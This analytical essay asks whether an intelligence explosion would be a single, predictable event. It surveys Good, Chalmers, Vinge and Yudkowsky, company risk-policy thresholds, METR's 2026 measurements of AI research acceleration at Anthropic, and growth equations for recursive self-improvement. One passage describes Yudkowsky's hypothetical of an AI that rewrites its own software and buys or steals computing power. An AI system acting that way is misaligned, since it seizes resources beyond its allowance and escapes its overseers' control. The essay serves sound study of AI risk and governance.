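# Would an intelligence explosion be a single, predictable event?

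## The idea of an intelligence explosion and what the single-event view adds

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI systems do AI research, so that AI capabilities improve far faster than they could with human researchers alone. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. Philosophers, science-fiction writers and AI researchers have argued over it since, often using the looser term "the singularity".

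Many defenders of the idea write of *the* intelligence explosion, meaning a single event with a particular start date, pace and endpoint. Critics reply that nobody has defined the process well enough to justify the word "the". The defenders made rather different claims, so judging this criticism requires knowing what each of them claimed.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only one paragraph for the argument. Its steps are these:

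1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

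Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition, but step 4 is less certain than the word "unquestionably" suggests. A machine able to design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, or take fifty years to do it, and a long run of small, slow improvements would satisfy step 3 without an explosion. Good's standard for an explosion was loose. In a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained that "explosive" meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", but gave no specific rate. Good allowed in the same essay that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there was none. Good also considered a machine too selfish to design its own replacement, and suggested that people could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

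Later writers have often left out the proviso in step 5. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, both quote Good's paragraph and stop just before it. Without the proviso, the sentence reads as a promise, which Good did not intend. In the 1965 paper, he cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth £100,000 million or more to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, but warned that "the sign is uncertain", so its value could be negative. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had named utopia and the extermination of the human race as the two possible results, and had thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Researchers now call the property Good wanted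 alignment, which means that an AI system pursues the aims its makers or users intend.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers set out to make the argument precise enough that a sceptic would have to say which step was wrong. Three labels do most of the work. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, and each of them holds only if no "defeater" gets in the way:

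1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

The time limits are generous, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades, although Chalmers thought that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers was careful not to define a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, since that would make the conclusion nearly empty. The exception for defeaters is still a large qualification. Prinz (2013) pointed out in a reply that the likelihood of superintelligence now depends on the likelihood of defeaters, and Chalmers himself thought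 a lack of motivation, or active prevention, was most likely to stop an explosion.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain appears to be a machine, which people could in time simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He supports the second by arguing that most ways of building AI are "extendible", meaning that whoever has the method can easily improve it. The third premise is Good's step 4, and Chalmers states the assumption that Good had passed over with the word "unquestionably". This assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

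Whether successive generations of AI reach superintelligence depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Suppose that superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase on some sensible measure of capability. If every generation builds a successor 10% more capable than itself, the 49th generation passes that mark, since 1.1^49 is about 107. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, capability levels off about 21% above where it began, however many generations follow.

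Neither calculation includes a timescale, so forty-nine generations might take a year or five centuries. Chalmers gets the speed from a separate assumption, that systems beyond the human level would run on much faster hardware, and notes that an "intelligence explosion" and a "speed explosion" are logically independent. In a speed explosion, designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and the designers themselves run on those computers. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers says, but a reader who meets both arguments together can easily think that Good's argument shows how fast intelligence would grow as well as that it would grow.

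Chalmers's paper drew 26 commentaries. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about four contributors as wholehearted believers, eleven or so as sympathetic, three as mild sceptics and seven as thorough ones. He regretted that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, on which the success of the argument might largely depend. The reply also repeats a parody from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to be better at teaching than every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects a teaching explosion, yet the parody has the same form as Good's paragraph, so form alone cannot establish the conclusion. A defender has to show that designing AI differs from teaching in the relevant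 way. Chalmers thought a defender could do so, because the capacity limits of the human brain may hold teaching back.

### The bare hypothesis and five additions

The mechanism that Good and Chalmers describe is now called recursive self-improvement. AI helps make more capable AI, which then helps more, however much of the work humans still do. This need not lead to an explosion. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord includes cases in which the loop only multiplies the speed of progress and others in which the gains quickly fade.

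Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and authors disagree about where it begins and ends and how long it lasts. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of weeks or less, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast take-off as one that takes minutes, hours or days. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) treats both as canonical statements and splits a fast catastrophic take-off into six conditions. One is the existence of a superintelligent agent, and others concern how quickly the agent can gain knowledge it lacks and how quickly it can turn knowledge into control over the world.

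The bare hypothesis is that a feedback loop running through AI research may greatly speed up AI progress. Even this is contentious. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), for example, rejects the growth assumptions behind it. The single-event view adds five further claims: the explosion has a definite start; it runs at one characteristic speed; it has one direction, with all the abilities that matter rising together; it happens in one system; and people can know in advance how it ends. In the hopeful version, it ends with machines that look after people.

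The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge probably did the most to make an intelligence explosion sound like an event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called it an event and expected it between 2005 and 2030. Compared with the other three authors, though, Vinge holds only some of the five commitments.

| | Start | Speed | Direction | Systems | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
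| Good | The first ultraintelligent machine | Faster than any science before | All intellectual activities | One or several, "a matter of definition" | Open |
| Vinge | 2005 to 2030, with a trigger that may surprise even its makers | Probably faster than any earlier technical revolution | Beyond human models | Computers, networks, human–computer interfaces or enhanced brains | Open, possibly "pretty bad" |
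| Chalmers | The first AI+, within centuries | Decades, perhaps years | Only abilities linked to design ability | A succession of systems | Open |
| Yudkowsky | When reinvested improvements sustain themselves; date probably unknowable | Very fast in one scenario out of three | General problem-solving power | One AI in the fast scenario, possibly a group | Depends on the AI's goals |

Nobody in the table holds all five, and the last column is the most one-sided, since none of the four claimed to know that things would turn out well. Yudkowsky wrote that a very fast take-off is not necessarily either bad or good. Present-day defenders are no more confident. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, even an aligned superintelligence would solve only some of the problems an explosion raises, partly because some of them would arrive before it does.

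Good thought that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they counted as one machine or several would be a matter of definition. The 1962 essay argues that a single "oracle" under United Nations control would be desirable because it would keep the machines from coming into conflict. Some current defenders no longer speak of a single intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better software alone, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs expanded chip production as well.

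Yudkowsky comes nearest to the full single-event view. In one scenario from the 2013 paper, the first system to achieve sustainable returns on improving itself rewrites its own software, buys or steals computing power, and soon afterwards has its own molecular factories. This scenario has a threshold, a single system and a very fast pace. But it is one of three. The others are an "intelligence fizzle", in which each round of improvement yields too little to keep the process going, and an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Yudkowsky describes the three as points on a spectrum that combines several potentially independent dimensions, so critics who object that "fast", "sudden" and "local" are separate properties are agreeing with him. Yudkowsky also lists the date of an intelligence explosion among the things we probably cannot know.

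So the criticism fails if it is aimed at a school of thinkers who believe in a single, uniform, beneficial event with a predictable date. It applies better to readers who take the date from one author, the pace from a second and the good outcome from a third, and assume they were all describing the same thing.

### Three schools that cannot all be right

Yudkowsky complained about this in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation he had founded. The essay divides talk of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

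The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, observes that technology helps produce more technology and so advances faster over time. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's event-horizon school is that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than any gadget could. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as such a mind to know what it would do. The essay places Good and Yudkowsky in the third, the intelligence-explosion school. Its core claim is the feedback loop, and its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so progress surges to superintelligence before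 it meets physical limits.

The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might predict the state of the world in 2099 by extending the historical curve of computer hardware past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If Vinge's strong claim is true, nobody can make that prediction, because it would require outguessing a superhuman mind. If Yudkowsky's is true, the extended curve is wrong, because its slope reflects the speed of human engineers, who would no longer be doing the engineering.

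Vinge used hardware trends to predict a date range for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. This is consistent with Vinge's claim that "our models must be discarded", because the trends cover the period when humans are still doing the work, and the claim concerns what comes after. Kurzweil's curves continue past that point. They put the singularity in 2045, some fifteen years after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, and those fifteen years fall in the period that Vinge thought no human model could cover. The two views are therefore incompatible, since the same event cannot be both unpredictable in principle and predictable from a known curve.

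People still mix up the schools despite Yudkowsky's criticism of them, and he has contributed to the confusion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, introduces Good's intelligence explosion and cites Vinge and Kurzweil together as later authors who called it the singularity.

Taken separately, these commitments raise questions that evidence can help answer. When would an explosion begin, if AI systems take over AI research piece by piece? What determines how fast the feedback loop runs, and when does faster progress become runaway growth? Which abilities would grow, and on what scale could anyone measure them? How precisely could anyone date an explosion in advance, or detect one already under way, and how accurate have take-off forecasts been so far? Would there be one explosion or several, in one system or in many?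 Could anyone guarantee that the outcome would be good for people?

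## When an intelligence explosion would begin

When an intelligence explosion would begin depends on what counts as the start. Writers and companies have variously defined it as the arrival of a certain kind of machine, AI doing a certain share of research, progress reaching a certain speed, or the loss of human direction. The same laboratory could reach one of these points years before another.

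### What could count as the start

Good's explosion starts with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay written with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, sets a lower bar. The machine only has to match a good human AI researcher, so that it can understand its own design and think of ways to improve it. A system just bright enough to run a household would not do, because human thinking would still set the pace of research. The explosion starts when a suitably qualified system "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.)

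Loosemore and Goertzel deliberately leave out the build-up so that they can argue about what such a machine would set off without also arguing about whether anyone can build it. They also don't require an explosion to be fast. A climb to a thousand times the human level over a century would still be "an explosion of sorts".

Comparing an AI system to a new employee works well if its abilities arrive together. But a system might write code better than most engineers and still choose research projects badly, and then it is hard to say whether it counts as a new employee yet.

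Full automation of AI research avoids this difficulty because it requires AI systems to be able to do all the research and engineering that goes into making better AI. The news site The Decoder describes a scenario of this kind from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In that scenario, computing power is the only remaining limit on the pace of progress.

The tasks that make up AI research keep changing, which makes it hard to say when all of them have been automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It notes that as AI takes over more of this work, people may move to checking that the AI systems designed and ran the experiments correctly. If checking counts as research, a laboratory that requires human checks never reaches full automation,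 however fast its research goes.

A third approach is to measure the speed of progress. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2026) sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", the point where AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. After readers noticed that the February 2026 version could mean two things, Anthropic clarified in April that AI must double the rate of progress in overall capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. Progress may speed up much less than productivity, because researchers may spend the time they save waiting for computers, or may find that the easy ideas have gone.

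OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, included both a machine test and a speed test in its April 2025 version. A model reached the "critical" level for self-improvement if it either amounted to a superhuman research scientist or produced a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept that up for several months. A lower level, "high", required only that the model help every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Both companies therefore measure speed, but the other company sets its threshold at twice the past pace, while OpenAI sets its most serious one at five times.

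In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion without referring to speed. Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, was giving a personal view. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron tools to make more and stronger iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball thinks this has never happened, even with people, who do not design their children's brains.

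Weak recursion, in which AI helps people develop AI, has been happening for years, so it doesn't give an intelligence explosion a useful starting date. Strong recursion, in which AI develops its successors unaided, would be new, but it is a poor guide to how fast AI improves. An AI system might design its successors slowly, while people using AI tools might make progress very quickly. Ball accepts that people using AI tools could progress that quickly, and that weak recursion might raise capabilities faster over the next year or so than ever before. If an explosion is defined by how fast capabilities rise, it could happen without strong recursion.

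### One history, three starting dates

A small calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 human researchers, and the first AI system that can do one researcher's job joins them at time zero. From then on, the amount of research that AI contributes doubles every six months. The human staff stays the same size, and progress is proportional to the total amount of research. After *t* years, the pace of progress as a multiple of the human-only pace is

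1 + 2^(2*t*) / 1000

Three of the definitions then give these dates:

| Definition of the start | Years after time zero | Pace (human-only = 1) | Share of research done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI able to do a researcher's job | 0 | 1.001 | 0.1% |
| AI doubles the rate of progress | 5.0 | 2 | 50% |
| AI does 99% of the research | 8.3 | 100 | 99% |

(The last row stands in for full automation, which this laboratory never quite reaches because the humans keep working.)

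The dates are more than eight years apart, although they all come from the same curve. The AI contribution doubles every six months throughout, so none of the dates marks a change in the trend. By the time the pace has doubled, the laboratory has made as much progress in five years as humans alone would have made in 5.7, a difference outsiders might hardly notice. By the 99% mark, when research is almost fully automated, it has made about 80 years' worth. Someone who waited until then to speak of an explosion would do so only after all that progress had been made.

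The gaps between the dates also depend on the assumptions. If the AI contribution doubled every year instead, the three dates would be spread over nearly 17 years. If progress rose only with the square root of total research, the doubling would come after 5.8 years, but the dates for the first AI researcher and the 99% mark would not change. So two people who agree on a definition may still have to revise their dates by different amounts when they learn something new about how research works.

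### Where Anthropic stood in autumn 2026

The best evidence on a real laboratory comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, and spending on running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the study at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

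METR tracked capabilities with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

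When an intelligence explosion appears to begin depends partly on which models an observer can see. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models the company had not released. People outside the company would have seen a smaller acceleration at a later date.

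METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's threshold concerns progress attributable to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, a little short of doubling. The uncertainty is wide enough that the company could be above or below the threshold. The comparison periods also differ, because Anthropic's threshold refers to progress from 2018 to 2024, and about half of METR's baseline falls after 2024.

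Ball objects that training is only one use of computing power. Anthropic also runs finished models to write code, design experiments and generate data, and every leading laboratory has greatly increased its spending on this since METR's baseline period. AI is still a cause under this objection, since the computing power is used to run the AI labour. But the objection suggests that the loop depends on money as well as cleverness, so it might slow down if the money ran short. Ball also suspects that human researchers usually specify the "well-specified tasks". He concludes that the study is good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR's own account is compatible with this. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

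Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

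Other surveys give reason for the same caution. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

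Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that there had been cuts. But METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

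The figure of 1.9 could be too high, because the index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster than it was. It could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it was not confident in this finding.

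METR's finding seems unlikely to simply reflect its expectations. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR says it would normally expect diminishing returns and the dependence of progress on computing power to prevent one unless other inputs grew remarkably.

METR's main result concerns speed, but Anthropic has also tried to measure who does the work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

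According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Work counts as "led" by AI at level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning that AI at least did large parts of the task under close direction. None of it was at level 5.

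Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate them, so the exact figure is less reliable than the direction of change. The estimate also measures a share of the work, and a quarter of the work may not produce a quarter of the progress.

Whether an intelligence explosion had begun at Anthropic by the autumn of 2026 depends on the definition. If weak recursion is enough, it had begun years earlier. If AI must double the past rate of progress, the company was close to that threshold and perhaps past it, though well short of OpenAI's fivefold pace. Anthropic had no measured work at level 5, so it had reached neither full automation nor strong recursion. Under Loosemore and Goertzel's test, the answer depends on whether a system that can lead a quarter of the research under supervision counts as a qualified colleague.

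### The reply from vague boundaries

A defender of the idea can accept all of this without thinking it makes an intelligence explosion any less real. Heaps of sand exist, even though no particular grain turns a collection of grains into a heap. The American recession that began in December 2007 was real, even though the committee of economists that dates recessions did not announce its start until December 2008, and had to weigh several measures of output, income and employment to decide. The Industrial Revolution changed the world, but its start is also hard to date. Historians often place it in Britain around 1760, although estimates of national output show little acceleration until decades later.

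Loosemore and Goertzel allow that the intelligence explosion they discuss could be seen as the latest phase of one that has been under way for a very long time. They think this phase still deserves its own name, because machines that create machines more intelligent than themselves would be something new.

This reply refutes the argument that an intelligence explosion cannot happen because nobody can say exactly when it would start. In the worked example, the laboratory's pace goes from normal to a hundred times normal in just over eight years, which is a dramatic change whichever start date one picks. But making this reply means giving up the claim that the explosion has a definite start, which is one of the claims the critics objected to.

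The comparison with recessions also makes the defenders' case look a little stronger than it is. Output, income and employment tend to fall within months of one another, so a dispute over definitions usually moves the start of a recession by a quarter or two, whereas the proposed starting points for an intelligence explosion might be many years apart. Economists also date recessions afterwards, but people want to know about an intelligence explosion while there is still time to act. A further difficulty is how soon statistics could reveal a change of pace.

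An intelligence explosion might have a starting point that does not depend on anyone's choice of definition. The chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, for example, dies out below a certain threshold and grows above it. Yudkowsky's version of the intelligence explosion has a similar threshold, at which improvements begin to sustain themselves. If AI research works like that, the explosion has a true starting point even if nobody notices it at the time. Whether it does depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and we cannot settle the question from the smoothness of the test scores.

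### Rules that need a trigger

A rule that takes effect when an intelligence explosion begins needs a more precise definition of the start than historians do. Anthropic's policy shows what goes wrong when the definition is vague. From March 2025, it had two thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of entry-level researchers, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. If a model crossed the lower threshold, the company had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the most pressing risks of its models pursuing the wrong goals.

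In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

The evidence for the decision was weak. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer measure how capable it was. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of staff. In its original review of the same risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. In the worked example,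 the substantial speed-up comes at the five-year mark and full automation at the 8.3-year mark, so a company that watches only for full automation would miss the speed-up.

Anthropic rewrote its policy that month, but the threshold based on doubled progress soon proved hard to apply too. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition. A few days later, after reading METR's study and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

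Only some of this change reflects real progress between August and November. METR also reviewed the public and private versions of the August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood against the policy. Even if everyone involved is honest, this leaves the company interpreting a rule meant to restrain it.

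The threshold refers to overall capabilities, and by that measure Anthropic was close to it. If the threshold had referred to the productivity of researchers, and if Anthropic had believed its employees' estimates, the company would have been at 12 times the old level and far past the threshold. Anthropic clarified in April, seven months before METR's results, that it meant overall capabilities, so it cannot have chosen that reading to suit the results.

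Lawmakers face the same choice, and statutes are harder to amend than company policies. Ball argues against banning the use of AI to improve AI, because that would outlaw a long-standing practice and restrict safety work, much of which now relies on AI to monitor other AI systems and study how they work. A ban on strong recursion would be far narrower, but it might apply too late, since weak recursion could produce dangerous abilities in cryptography, biology or chemistry first.

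Ball's own proposals mostly avoid the problem. They would require the largest AI companies to host outside evaluators, disclose worrying incidents, maintain strong cybersecurity and submit to audits, whether or not anyone has decided that an explosion has begun.

Where a law does need a trigger, legislators can choose a precise line even though the underlying process has none. Most countries set the voting age at 18, for example, although people mature gradually. The difficulty is finding a measure as easy to check as age. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation, AI progress and oversight, and recommend combining them because none is reliable alone. They suggest that companies could report some of them to governments in confidence, including how they divide their computing power and how much of their research budget they spend on capital, such as computers, rather than on people.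 A law could attach duties to figures like these and make the duties stricter as the figures rise, provided that someone other than the company can verify the figures.

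## What determines how fast the feedback loop runs

Two opposing effects determine how fast the loop runs. Better AI adds to the research on the next generation of AI, which speeds up progress. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Many recent models of an intelligence explosion build on an equation from economics that compares the two effects.

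### The growth equation

Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 as part of a theory of how research drives economic growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University shows how later authors adapted it to AI. It starts as

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- *A* is the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a given amount of computing power can do when it runs that software. *Ȧ* is the speed at which *A* rises.
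- *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) is the effect of adding researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put λ at 1 or below, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers produces smaller and smaller percentage gains as *A* rises.

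While people do the research, *L* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, *L* depends on *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If *C* is the amount of computing power, then *L* = *CA*. Putting this into the equation and holding *C* fixed gives

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β) = c A^(1+ε)

where *c* = δC^λ is a constant and ε (epsilon) = λ − β. The percentage growth rate of software is then cA^ε. If ε is positive, each doubling of software comes sooner than the last. If ε is zero, software doubles at regular intervals. If ε is negative, each doubling takes longer than the one before, even though AI is doing all the research.

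Researchers usually report the returns ratio, *r* = λ/β. Since ε = β(*r* − 1), growth accelerates when *r* is above 1. Over the long run, *r* is the number of times software doubles each time research labour doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the labour produces one and a half doublings of software, more than enough to supply the next doubling of labour. If *r* is 0.5, it produces only half a doubling of software, which is too little. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is roughly the claim that *r* is at least 1.

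Ord instead uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when *r* is above 1 under either definition, but the values can differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, *r* is 2 as defined here and 1.5 in Ord's paper.

Ord also points out that the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because the AI researchers in it become cheaper and more numerous but no cleverer. Real developers could make them cleverer as well, so Ord thinks the equation gives something of a lower bound on what might happen.

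### What different values of r imply

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a working paper from September 2026, uses the equation. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Its central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make *r* about 1.386. One estimate it cites has a 90% interval for *r* of 0.727 to 2.094.

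*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates what the central estimates imply if software initially doubles every 4.5 months. The table extends the calculation to both ends of the interval and to the threshold, with β and the starting growth rate unchanged.

| *r* | ε | Software gain in the first year | Longer-run course | Gain needed before growth is ten times as fast |
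|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | −0.28 | 4.5-fold | Each doubling takes 21% longer than the last | Never happens |
| 1 | 0 | 6.3-fold | A doubling every 4.5 months | Never happens |
| 1.386 | 0.39 | 26-fold | Infinite at 16.65 months | About 370-fold |
| 2.094 | 1.10 | Infinite within the year | Infinite at about 5.9 months | 8-fold |

In the central case, the first doubling takes 3.9 months, the second 3.0 and the third 2.3. Each doubling takes about 24% less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into 16.65 months. The GovAI paper treats this infinity as a sign that the equation no longer applies. Li and colleagues offer their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. The equation also leaves out the generation time, which is the delay between one improvement and the next that builds on it. Adding a fixed delay removes the infinity.

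The earlier part of the curve matters more in practice. The GovAI paper calculates that progress could become ten times as fast after about a year and a half of full automation, according to Dong Jing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. The central row of the table gives a similar figure of 15 months.

The interval for *r* therefore includes both a gradual slowdown and a runaway within six months. The single-event view requires an explosion to have one characteristic speed, but the equation can't determine that speed until someone measures *r* much more precisely. Even at the slow end, software would improve 4.5-fold in a year, which is fast by ordinary standards and could cause plenty of trouble without an explosion.

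### Why λ is above 1

The value of 1.40 for λ is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped one another enough to more than make up for duplicated work. Neither Ord's version of the equation nor the one in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows a value this high.

The value also implies a speedup that nobody forecasts. According to GovAI's paper, full automation would turn a workforce of thousands into the equivalent of millions. Taken literally, λ = 1.40 means that this thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress about 16,000-fold overnight.

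A likely explanation is that λ includes the effect of computing power. Suppose progress depends one-third on researchers and two-thirds on the computers they use for experiments, and computing power has grown 1.5 times as fast as the number of researchers. Someone who counted only researchers would credit them with both effects and find λ = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1.5), or about 1.33. But computing power stays fixed in the explosion that the equation describes, so this estimate would be too high.

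As Tadepalli explains, the level of technology has no natural units, so historical data can identify the ratio of λ to β, *r*, directly but not the separate exponents. It is therefore too quick to cap λ at 1 and leave β at 1.01, which gives *r* = 0.99 and no explosion. If *r* stays at 1.386, lowering λ to 1 means lowering β to 0.72. The equation then reaches infinity after 23 months instead of 17, and the first year brings a 13-fold gain instead of a 26-fold one. The high λ makes the explosion arrive sooner, but *r* determines whether it happens at all. If λ is high because of computing power, *r* for labour alone is also too high, which is a more serious problem.

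### How researchers estimate r

The usual way to estimate *r* is based on the period when people did the research. If software and the research workforce both grow steadily, the equation requires L^λ and A^β to grow at the same rate, so *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by that of the workforce. For example, if software doubled every year while the workforce doubled every 18 months, *r* would be 1.5.

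Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gathered evidence on software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers in each field. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts *r* above 1. Dong reports that the studies behind GovAI's paper, which cover three subfields of AI, have central estimates of *r* from about 1.2 to 1.9.

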